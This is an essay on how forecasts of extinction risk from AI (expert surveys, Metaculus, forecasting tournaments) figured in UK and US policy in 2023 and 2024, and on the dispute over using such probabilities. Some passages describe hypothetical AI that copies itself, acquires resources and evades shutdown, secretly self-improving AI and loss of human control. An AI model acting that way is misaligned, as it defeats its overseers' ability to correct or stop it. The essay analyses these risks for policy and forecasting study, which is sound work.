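The UK government had already promised, in its National AI Strategy of September 2021, to take seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence whose goals diverge from people's, but this was one sentence in a strategy about economic growth. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and millions of people were soon using a chatbot that could write essays and computer code.

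OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter collected over 25,000 signatures in five weeks, according to Metaculus, but no laboratory stopped. When a reporter at the White House asked on 30 March about one researcher's prediction that everyone on Earth would die, people in the room laughed.

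In April Rishi Sunak's government committed £100 million to a taskforce on large AI models, partly so that Britain could build some of its own. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google on 1 May to speak freely about the dangers. On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and President Biden joined them briefly. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked senators to regulate his industry. On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the statement they issued afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed.

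Six days after that meeting, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Sunak's three visitors signed it. On 7 June, during a trip to Washington, Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

In July seven US companies made voluntary promises to the White House on testing and security. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums between 13 September and 6 December, including one on "doomsday scenarios". On 30 October Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers to report their largest training runs to the government. At a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the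 United States and China, signed a declaration accepting that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

### What officials said had moved them

Sunak explained himself most fully in a speech on 26 October. He quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence and described its signatories as hundreds of leading experts. He also said that other experts thought such a disaster would never happen, and he told people they didn't need to lose sleep over it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had read the same sentence to the European Parliament in September.

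Biden's concern seems to have come from things he saw and heard. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that aides had shown the president fake images of himself and his dog, and that he had heard cloned voices. Reed added that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which Biden watched at Camp David, had given the president more to worry about. Harris, speaking in London on the first day of the summit, applied the word "existential" to harms other than extinction. She asked whether it was not existential for an old man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

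None of these accounts includes a probability or a date. A prime minister can more easily defend quoting the sentence than quoting a forecasters' median, because the sentence relies only on the standing of its signatories, who included the heads of three companies that were building the technology.

Speeches are weak evidence of private motives, because speechwriters look for the most quotable authority. Sunak also had reasons to hold a summit that were unrelated to risk. The Independent's *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?* reported that his government wanted to put itself at the forefront internationally, and a summit would serve that purpose whatever the chance of extinction.

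### The 10 percent figure

One number did reach a mass audience that spring. It came from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a small research group that studies where AI is heading. Between June and August 2022, the group emailed about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 answered at least part of the questionnaire, a response rate of 17 percent.

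One question asked respondents to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. For the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", the mean answer was 14 percent and a quarter of respondents answered zero. The median was 5 percent, but 48 percent of respondents answered at least 10 percent, so almost nobody picked a number between 5 and 10. A headline could therefore sound calm by reporting that the typical researcher sees a 5 percent chance, or alarming by reporting that nearly half see at least a 10 percent chance.

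To find out whether respondents really had extinction in mind, the researchers asked random subsets of them one of two more explicit questions. One was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median answer was 5 percent. The other replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median was 10 percent. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. But different people answered the two questions, so the gap could be due to chance. The researchers also suggest that a specific scenario feels more probable than a general one.

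The alarming version spread in March 2023. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reported that "Nearly half of people are at ten percent or more". On 24 March, two days after the pause letter, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the *New York Times* that half of more than 700 academics and researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something close to it.

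Their sentence combined the total number of respondents with the result of a question that only 162 of them had answered, about 81 of whom gave 10 percent or more. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raised this objection in April. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team showed most questions to a random fraction of respondents to cover more ground, and that such a fraction represents the respondents fairly. She is right about that. If half of 162 randomly chosen people give 10 percent or more, the sampling error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the share among all respondents would probably be between 42 and 58 percent.

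The 83 percent who never replied are a bigger difficulty. If all of them had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10 percent, the share of the whole group at 10 percent or more would fall from 48 percent to about 8. If all of them had been worried, it would rise to 91. Neither extreme is plausible, and Grace offers evidence, mostly from the next survey, that the truth lies near the middle:

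- The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and the team paid people to take part, so the worried had no special reason to sign up.
- About 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people can have left in disgust at the questions about extinction.
- People who had hardly ever thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 percent as everyone else.

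The last check is the most persuasive, because such people had no cause to promote. But women replied about two-thirds as often as the average and expected less extreme outcomes. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but gave higher risk figures. Grace recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates and thinks they are mainly useful for refuting the belief that nobody who works on AI is worried.

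AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15 percent. The medians were again 5 or 10 percent depending on the wording, and the share of respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. These results came out only in January 2024, after the Bletchley summit. IFLScience reported the 5 percent as a "mean" in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, although the mean in the previous survey had been nearly three times the median. Grace ran another survey in 2024 but had not yet released its results when she wrote her defence of the method.

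The evidence clearly links the survey to newspaper coverage, but not to a head of government. Sunak and von der Leyen cited the researchers' signatures but not their probabilities. British civil servants did know about the survey, because they cited it in their footnotes.

### Forecasts in the official papers

On 26 October, the day of Sunak's speech, the UK government published its papers on AI risk, which it announced in *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The most revealing on forecasting is *Future risks of frontier AI*, by the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science. Its officials consulted more than 50 experts between April and September. They called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" because it depends on assumptions, often draws on too narrow a range of expertise, and leaves out matters such as regulation and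 public acceptance. This criticism fits well with the trend extrapolations and mathematical models cited there in the footnotes, but it applies less to crowd platforms such as Metaculus, whose forecasters can and regularly do consider regulation.

A few paragraphs later, the office reports that surveys between 2011 and 2022 put a 50 percent chance of human-level AI somewhere between 2040 and 2068, and adds that some public surveys and "prediction platforms expect AGI much sooner". For the platforms, it cites the Metaculus question on "weakly general AI", which officials consulted in October 2023, but it does not give the date Metaculus forecast. It also cites an opinion poll by the consultancy Public First, whose respondents expected human-level AI between 2030 and 2039 on average.

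The comparison was also uneven, because the Metaculus question sets a lower bar than the surveys do. None of this affected the paper's conclusion that concentrating on AGI "may not be productive". The office reasoned that a system can be dangerous without matching people at everything, so it organised the paper around particular capabilities.

The office gave no probability of extinction. It concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat, and that many experts thought the likelihood very low. The 10 percent figure appears in this part of the paper only in a footnote, in the title of Mitchell's critique. Officials had no agreed estimate to cite anyway, because superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed widely at the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, whose results were published that July.

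But the paper does reproduce the British intelligence profession's yardstick for turning words into numbers, on which "remote chance" means up to 5 percent and "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20 percent. The executive summary says that many experts see an existential threat as "highly unlikely". Read by the yardstick, those sceptical experts would put the risk at least twice as high as the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey did. The officials almost certainly meant the phrase in its everyday sense, but a reader in another department who was trained to use the scale could not be sure.

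Leaving out the number did not prevent alarming coverage either. The Journal (2023), an Irish news site, opened its report by saying there was insufficient evidence to rule out a threat to humanity. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, Stuart Armstrong, who ran a company working on AI alignment, said the government was making "the bold claim" that frontier AI might pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. The phrase "insufficient evidence to rule out" has the same fault as "cannot rule out" in the intelligence reports that Stastny and Lehner examined.

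The main discussion paper for the summit, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, cited the surveys only on when human-level machine intelligence might arrive. It reported that in some of them the median researcher gave more than a 10 percent chance of this happening by 2035. A footnote listed the response rates of 17 to 20 percent and mentioned the criticism. The section on loss of control included no probability and noted instead that experts disagreed. Elsewhere, the paper cited forecasts to show that recent progress had exceeded the expectations of forecasters and machine-learning experts.

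They were much more comfortable with trends. Many of the paper's figures on computing power and data come from Epoch, a research institute that measures and extrapolates AI progress. *Powerful Predictions*, a survey of how AI forecasting reaches policy, records that Epoch also advised the department responsible for the paper. One footnote takes a reported $50 million for the computing behind GPT-4, triples it every year for seven years and gets $150 billion, though the correct result is about $109 billion. Trends may have got more space because an official can check the arithmetic with a calculator, which isn't possible for a median forecast of extinction.

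The Government Office for Science also wrote five scenarios for 2030, without probabilities. In one, open-source developers produce autonomous agents that few people can control. In another, a company releases something it calls AGI that nobody can fully test. The other three describe mass unemployment, widespread misuse of moderately capable systems, and AI that disappoints its investors. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* says officials wrote the scenarios quickly for the summit and consulted over 70 experts on them and on the paper about future risks. The office's later *AI Scenarios 2030* claims that they "have been used widely across government". The office is judging its own work and names no decision that followed, but there is no similar claim for any numerical forecast from that year.

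Officials took short timelines from people close to the laboratories. Matt Clifford, an adviser to Sunak who later prepared the Bletchley summit, said on television in June that within two years models could be dangerous enough to kill many people. Just before the summit, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) told ministers that it expected a handful of companies to finish training models in the first half of 2024, and that these could bring another significant jump in capabilities. Amodei warned a Senate subcommittee in July that within two or three years AI might supply the missing steps for making biological weapons.

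Parliamentary committees were also reluctant to use numbers. In August the House of Commons science committee listed twelve challenges for AI governance and put the "existential challenge" last. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee, which had received evidence from Epoch, concluded that existential risks would almost certainly not materialise within three years and were highly likely not to do so within a decade. On the intelligence yardstick "highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent, which would leave a 10 to 20 percent chance that they do.

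There is less evidence from the Senate, because Schumer held his forums behind closed doors. *Powerful Predictions* notes that the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, attended the 6 December forum. It does not connect any forecast to a senator, though its author did not have time to look for such uses in detail. Public accounts of that year's hearings and forums don't credit a forecasting platform or prediction market with changing a senator's mind.

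At the Bletchley summit, governments commissioned regular advice about the future of AI. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) announced that the countries present would support an international report led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They chose a panel of scientists to review published evidence, which is how governments already receive advice on climate change.

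### A workshop for US policymakers

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute made the most direct attempt to put forecasts in front of American officials. In the weeks after the pause letter, they held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways to find out which policies would most reduce the existential risk from AI. The roughly 20 participants were either specialists in AI or AI policy or Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their forecasting record.

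The organisers first wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how quickly AI improved, whether one system or several dominated, and how much companies and countries cooperated.

- In "The Pause Perdures", society decides to stop at systems slightly better than GPT-4 and enforces the limit.
- In "Gatekeeper", a multinational body controls a single superintelligent system and prevents rivals.
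- In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", people hand more and more decisions to competing AI systems, and by 2030 the human population is falling sharply without most people knowing it.
- In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly uses AI to improve AI, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

The specialists then listed and ranked developments that would push the world towards each scenario. For the twenty or so most important, the group identified policies that might matter and turned them into forecasting questions. Most of the questions were conditional, either on an event that might prompt a policy or on the policy itself. Hardly anyone had produced such forecasts for AI.

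Participants most favoured two measures. One would restrict application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other software sends requests to a model, so that an AI agent could not keep calling a model to improve itself. The other would control the export of powerful models, making it illegal for Americans to release them openly. Participants put the probability that agents would improve their own surrounding software at 90 percent without API restrictions, 67 percent with them, and 60 percent with both measures.

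They also thought that Washington was unlikely to adopt either. The table gives the median forecasts that Metaculus published.

| Policy | Probability |
|---|---|
| US limits on computing capacity by 2027 | 15% |
| Compulsory reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% |
| Chip firmware that tracks use, enforced by 2028 | 7% |
| API restrictions by 2027 | 7% |
| API restrictions and export controls on models by 2027 | 5% |
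| US–China treaty on transparency about large training runs by 2030 | 16% |

If API restrictions have a 7 percent chance of adoption and would lower the probability of self-improvement by 23 points, their expected effect is a reduction of 1.6 points. A campaign that raised the chance of adoption by 10 points would reduce the probability by another 2.3. The exercise was meant to show advocates where campaigning would be effective. Metaculus did not point out that the combined figures, taken literally, also imply that API restrictions, the favourite policy, would do little without the other measure. If API restrictions have a 7 percent chance and both measures together have a 5 percent chance, then API restrictions alone have a 2 percent chance, and the answers are consistent only if self-improvement remains about 85 percent likely in that case.

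But the forecasts are too weak to rely on that heavily. Five or six people answered each question on average, so the median depended on two or three of them, and Metaculus asked readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative. The institute that helped design the exercise had just campaigned for a pause, and the scenario with the best outcome under human control is the one that includes a pause. None of the four scenarios resembles the British one in which AI disappoints.

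The finding that has since attracted the most interest is that meaningful US action was unlikely before 2027 unless an incident occurred. The organisers defined meaningful action as action that noticeably reduces existential risk. Participants put the chance of limits on computing power for training runs by 2025 at 10 percent, or 30 percent if a "moderate catastrophe" came first. They put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 80 percent.

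The definition of a moderate catastrophe weakens this point somewhat. It requires a disaster, or several within 30 days, that leads a head of state, cabinet member or similar official in one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. An event therefore counts only if a senior official has already paid attention to it, so it is unsurprising that policy becomes likelier afterward. The forecast doesn't separate the effect of the damage from the effect of the official's interest.

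The forecast of inaction had its real test in 2026, when incidents mounted, but one answer in the table looked doubtful within months. Workshop participants had given a 15 percent chance that companies would be required to report large training runs by 2026. Biden's order imposed that requirement in October 2023, without any disaster in between. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and it is debatable whether reporting alone reduces existential risk, but the participants had underestimated how quickly an administration could act without Congress. The order didn't include the API restrictions they preferred, and it asked only for a consultation on openly released models.

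### The four tests

The survey and the Metaculus question both existed before ChatGPT, so they could have influenced governments' response to it. But their timing is weak evidence that they did, because the survey had been public for almost four months when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the burst of official activity followed ChatGPT and GPT-4. The Center for AI Safety's sentence came too late to have prompted Sunak's discussion of existential threats with the heads of the laboratories, which took place six days earlier. The sentence may have helped him to announce a summit eight days after it was published, though officials had probably been working on the idea for longer than that.

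The evidence of influence doesn't go beyond citation. British officials cited a Metaculus question once, without its date, and cited the researcher surveys for their timelines. The executive order contains no visible trace of the workshop. In its account, Metaculus mentions no official who took part or had asked for the results. The passages of the British papers that deal with dates for AGI don't cite prediction markets, even in a footnote.

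Other factors could also explain why governments paid attention. Ministers could try ChatGPT themselves, the heads of the leading companies were telling them in person that the danger was real, and Sunak wanted an international role for Britain. The forecasts might still have had an indirect influence. Some of the people who signed letters or wrote newspaper articles had read the AI Impacts survey, and Harari and his co-authors used it as their opening evidence. If those people then persuaded the prime minister, the survey's influence would not show up in his papers. This is the best case for influence in 2023, but it rests on a survey of researchers, and nobody has shown a similar chain from Metaculus or a prediction market.

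The influence of the Metaculus citation is the easiest to judge. Without it, the Government Office for Science's text would have been half a sentence and a footnote shorter, with the same conclusion about AGI. Without the survey, the *New York Times* article would have opened differently and the British papers would have contained fewer dates. Judging whether Sunak would have called a summit without the citation or the survey would require the briefing notes he read before 7 June 2023. The British government normally transfers its files to the National Archives after twenty years, so historians may have to wait until the 2040s to read the notes.

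## 2023 to 2024: the dispute over extinction probabilities

In July 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute released the results of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which paid experts and superforecasters to debate the risk of human extinction for four months. By 2024 the debate had widened to whether governments should use extinction probabilities at all.

### An eightfold gap

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before ChatGPT came out. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change or catastrophic risk in general. The organisers offered each participant $2,000 to $10,000, depending on effort and accuracy. Participants forecast alone in the first of four stages and later worked in teams, revising their forecasts and writing down their reasons. The organisers gave prizes for reasons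 that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Forecasters can be rewarded for accuracy on a question that resolves in 2024, but not for correctly predicting human extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the reward. For dates beyond 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions with checkable answers. It found that people randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people scored on the real outcomes, and that both groups were more accurate than a control group. The method relies on careful people with similar information tending towards the truth, so it can't detect an error that most of them share.

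Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute's staff, explains that participants gave their own forecast for each distant date and also predicted the forecasts of the experts and the superforecasters. Participants were scored on their predictions of other people's forecasts, so their own probabilities of extinction, which later appeared in headlines, did not directly affect their scores.

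In March 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, two of the organisers, started the tournament three months later.

The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The table shows the median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction caused by AI, and the number of people who answered.

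| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports median forecasts for extinction from any cause by 2100 of 6 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters. In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, mistakenly gave these figures from memory as the forecasts for AI alone. The experts' actual figure for AI alone was half as high.

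Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely the longer it would be before events could prove them wrong. They note that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This evidence only concerns the most worried participants, but superforecasters can look for confirmation too, and they did worse than the experts on the AI questions that have since resolved.

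Participants had more practical complaints. One recalled waiting over a week for feedback from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and having forgotten the question by the time it arrived. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly across 59 questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his account, in which he also says he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and that many superforecasters took recent progress for the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments.

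His remark about expertise bears on how much weight the experts' 3 percent deserves. It is the median of 29 people from an unusual group of 80. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI extinction as a priority, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People who spend months of their free time debating human extinction probably find it more plausible than their colleagues do.

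The form of the question may matter even more than the choice of people. In the institute's survey of the public, respondents who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An institute employee, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the team but was probably smaller among people used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody had yet tested the effect on the experts. An effect a thousand times smaller would still lower the experts' estimate from 3 percent to 0.003 percent.

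Experts and superforecasters did agree that AI should get the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only when asked to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was yet spending anything on the risks. They thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, so they seem to have favoured AI for the extra resources because so few people worked on it.

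### What evidence would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller, more intensive format, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Twenty-two people worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were "concerned" experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. The institute picked the groups because they disagreed, so the gap between their views doesn't measure the spread of expert opinion.

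This time the forecast was about an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" in which, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. The institute had considered including a permanent dystopia but couldn't write criteria that satisfied its advisers, so the definition leaves out a future in which AI rules billions of living people forever. Many people who worry about AI would also call that a catastrophe. The groups were almost as far apart on a milder outcome, the death of more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. The median concerned participant gave it 32 percent and the median sceptic 1 percent.

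During the debate, the concerned participants' median forecast of existential catastrophe fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. The debate was not the only cause of these small changes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had been paying more attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. In this case government attention influenced the forecasts, and there is no sign that the forecasts influenced any government.

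The main task was to find "cruxes", questions whose answers, usually by 2030, would change participants' forecasts for 2100. For each candidate, a participant estimated the probability of the event, then the probability of catastrophe if it happened and if it didn't. The average of the two catastrophe estimates, weighted by how likely each case was, had to equal the participant's current forecast. The institute gives the example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and the chance of some reassuring event at 20 percent. If the event would lower the forecast to 6.2 percent, its absence must raise it to 29.7 percent.

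One of the best questions was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Karger says the sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance, and that it would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. These figures imply that a negative finding would lower their forecast only to 0.09 percent, so the sceptics expected the answer to change their view very little. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if there were no such finding by 2030. The answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

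The weak cruxes included the near-term economic effects of AI and progress in many of its abilities, which would hardly have changed either group's forecasts. These are among the easiest things for a government to measure, so a ministry could collect years of figures on AI and jobs without getting closer to knowing which side was right about extinction. One of the better indicators was whether the participants' own peers would change their minds.

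The two groups agreed on more than the headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and concerned participants a 40 percent chance, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years by causing human extinction, halving the population or making human life miserable. The concerned participants expected most of that risk to fall before 2100. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

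Those dates reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned participants were thinking of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. No study could test either starting point by 2030. The sceptics still took the risk seriously, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

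### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think none of these figures is well enough supported for a government to act on, whichever group it comes from. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government must give reasons when it restricts what people may do, and that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would fall hardest on the people and companies who benefit from such models.

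An official can pass on only the reasons the forecaster gives her. Narayanan and Kapoor identify three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic, and they think all three fail for forecasts of extinction by AI.

1. She can count past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, their "reference class". The choice of class always takes some judgement, which does little harm with cars and rather more with geopolitics. Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, could be compared with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. Forecasters of AI extinction have tried the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
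2. She can calculate from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because the solar system obeys known physics. Nobody has a tested model of how AI, companies and governments will behave over decades.
3. She can offer her own judgement and ask people to trust it. That trust has to rest on a record, and nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction.

Waiting until 2100 would not solve the third problem. Nobody could compare the forecasts after an extinction, and survival would barely distinguish them. The chance of avoiding an AI extinction by 2100 is 99.62 percent on the superforecasters' figure and 97 percent on the experts', so survival would favour the superforecasters by odds of only about 1.03 to 1.

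The two authors conclude that probabilities of doom "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". They object to governments basing policy on these estimates, but not to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise or an aid to private companies, and they favour numerical forecasts in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose questions are mostly about nearer and more checkable developments. When the two republished the essay in October 2026, as talk of p(doom) spread through politics, they added that policymakers were the readers they most wanted to reach and that the new estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024.

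### The replies

A product manager at Metaculus, who had previously worked for the Forecasting Research Institute, answered the original essay in 2024. The manager mainly argued that everyone in this debate forecasts, including Narayanan and Kapoor, because calling a risk "negligible" is also a claim about the future. The manager added that a number, unlike a word such as "negligible", has one meaning, and that it lets others see who changed their mind, when they did so, and who is repeatedly wrong about shorter-term questions.

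The reply cites the Russian invasion of Ukraine as an example. Metaculus opened a question about it on 11 December 2021. The community median was 34 percent four days later, 45 percent on 28 January and 70 percent on 11 February, while respected outlets were still publishing articles that confidently predicted either outcome. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example supports crowd forecasting but does little to answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who distinguish extinction from geopolitical events. The invasion question resolved within eleven weeks, and Russia had invaded Ukraine before.

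The manager borrows a closer comparison, nuclear escalation, from the nuclear policy scholar James Acton. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, so the record is almost useless, but governments still have to think about the risk. This shows that a state may act without a reference class, but not that it needs a percentage to do so, since governments can defend nuclear precautions by pointing to the warheads that exist.

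Another example in the reply contradicts itself. The manager imagines a person who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1 percent chance to a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise her extinction estimate to one in a thousand if that attack happened. But 1 percent of one in a thousand is one in a hundred thousand, which is already ten times her starting figure for the whole risk. Nobody could have caught the mistake if the example had used phrases like "very unlikely" and "rather more worrying" instead of numbers. The manager works on forecasting and made the mistake while defending these probabilities, which suggests that even specialists have little grasp of numbers this small.

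Karger makes a more modest case for the numbers. He says participants in congressional hearings on AI assume that the risk is big enough to matter but seldom state how big they think it is. With published forecasts, a senator can say that she is more or less worried than the experts and explain why. He compares this with inflation, where economists have surveyed professional forecasters since the 1960s and the Federal Reserve follows the results.

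The comparison works only in part. Inflation figures come out every month, so the Federal Reserve can learn which forecasters to trust, but it can't do that with extinction. Karger partly concedes this. He says policymakers will find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and much easier to rely on analysts who can explain what drives the outcome. He thinks his colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago use the retail sales index he helps produce because they can see the data and model behind it. His position is very close to Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation.

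Karger wants to use extinction probabilities mainly to make disagreement visible, while Narayanan and Kapoor object to using them to justify restricting people. An official could consistently accept both positions. But people use such numbers in ways their producers didn't intend, as the press coverage of the AI Impacts survey had already shown.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has a gap. If an estimate of 3 percent has no basis, neither does one of 0.0001 percent, and an official who rejects the forecasts still has to decide whether to act. Their principle puts the burden of proof on a government that wants to impose restrictions. Someone who believes that AI companies are exposing the public to a danger it never agreed to would put the burden on the companies. Forecasts can't settle which of them is right, because the disagreement is political.

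### What happened on the questions with answers

Some of the questions about AI have resolved, and forecasters mostly underestimated progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest in which paid forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. For June 2022 they expected about 13 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the best model scored 50 percent. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that Metaculus also uses in its question on general AI, they expected 44 percent and the best model scored 68 percent. Progress fell short of the forecast only on a test of whether image recognition withstands deliberate tampering. Steinhardt admitted that his own guesses had been further off than the forecasters'.

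He published those results in July 2022, while the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament was running, but the participants still guessed too low. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
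| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are not independent, since they all reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models. If they count as a single observation, they favour the experts over the superforecasters by odds of between 2 and 4 to 1. If they were independent, the odds would be about 65 to 1. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of training the most expensive AI by 2024 was also too low, at $35 million. Astral Codex Ten noted in 2023 that a leak had already put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million.

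Superforecasters do not always underestimate change. Both they and the experts overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The two groups performed equally well over all 38 resolved questions, so how they compare depends on whether one counts only the AI questions or the whole set. The AI questions seem more relevant to AI policy, but there are only a few of them.

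Typical forecasters in either group were also less accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the existing trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend. This is partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Still, it suggests that British officials had some reason in 2023 to prefer trends in computing power to opinions about the future.

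The institute had also hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose opinion about extinction deserved more weight, but it found no link. Participants who did best on the 38 questions were as worried about 2100 as those who did worst. Neither the superforecasters' scores in other tournaments nor the experts' better guesses about mathematics benchmarks are therefore a reason to trust their extinction estimates, which were 0.38 percent and 3 percent respectively. Reciprocal scoring doesn't settle the dispute either. The participants best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risks, but superforecasters scored higher on that measure only because they were good at predicting one another, and they are a small group who have spent a lot of time together.

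### Whom should an official believe?

It depends on what she needs to decide. If she is planning for what AI will be able to do in two years, she should give more weight to the AI experts than to the superforecasters, draw the trend line herself, and assume a crowd's median is probably too late. The results of Steinhardt's contest and the tournament support this, as do Todd's later comparisons.

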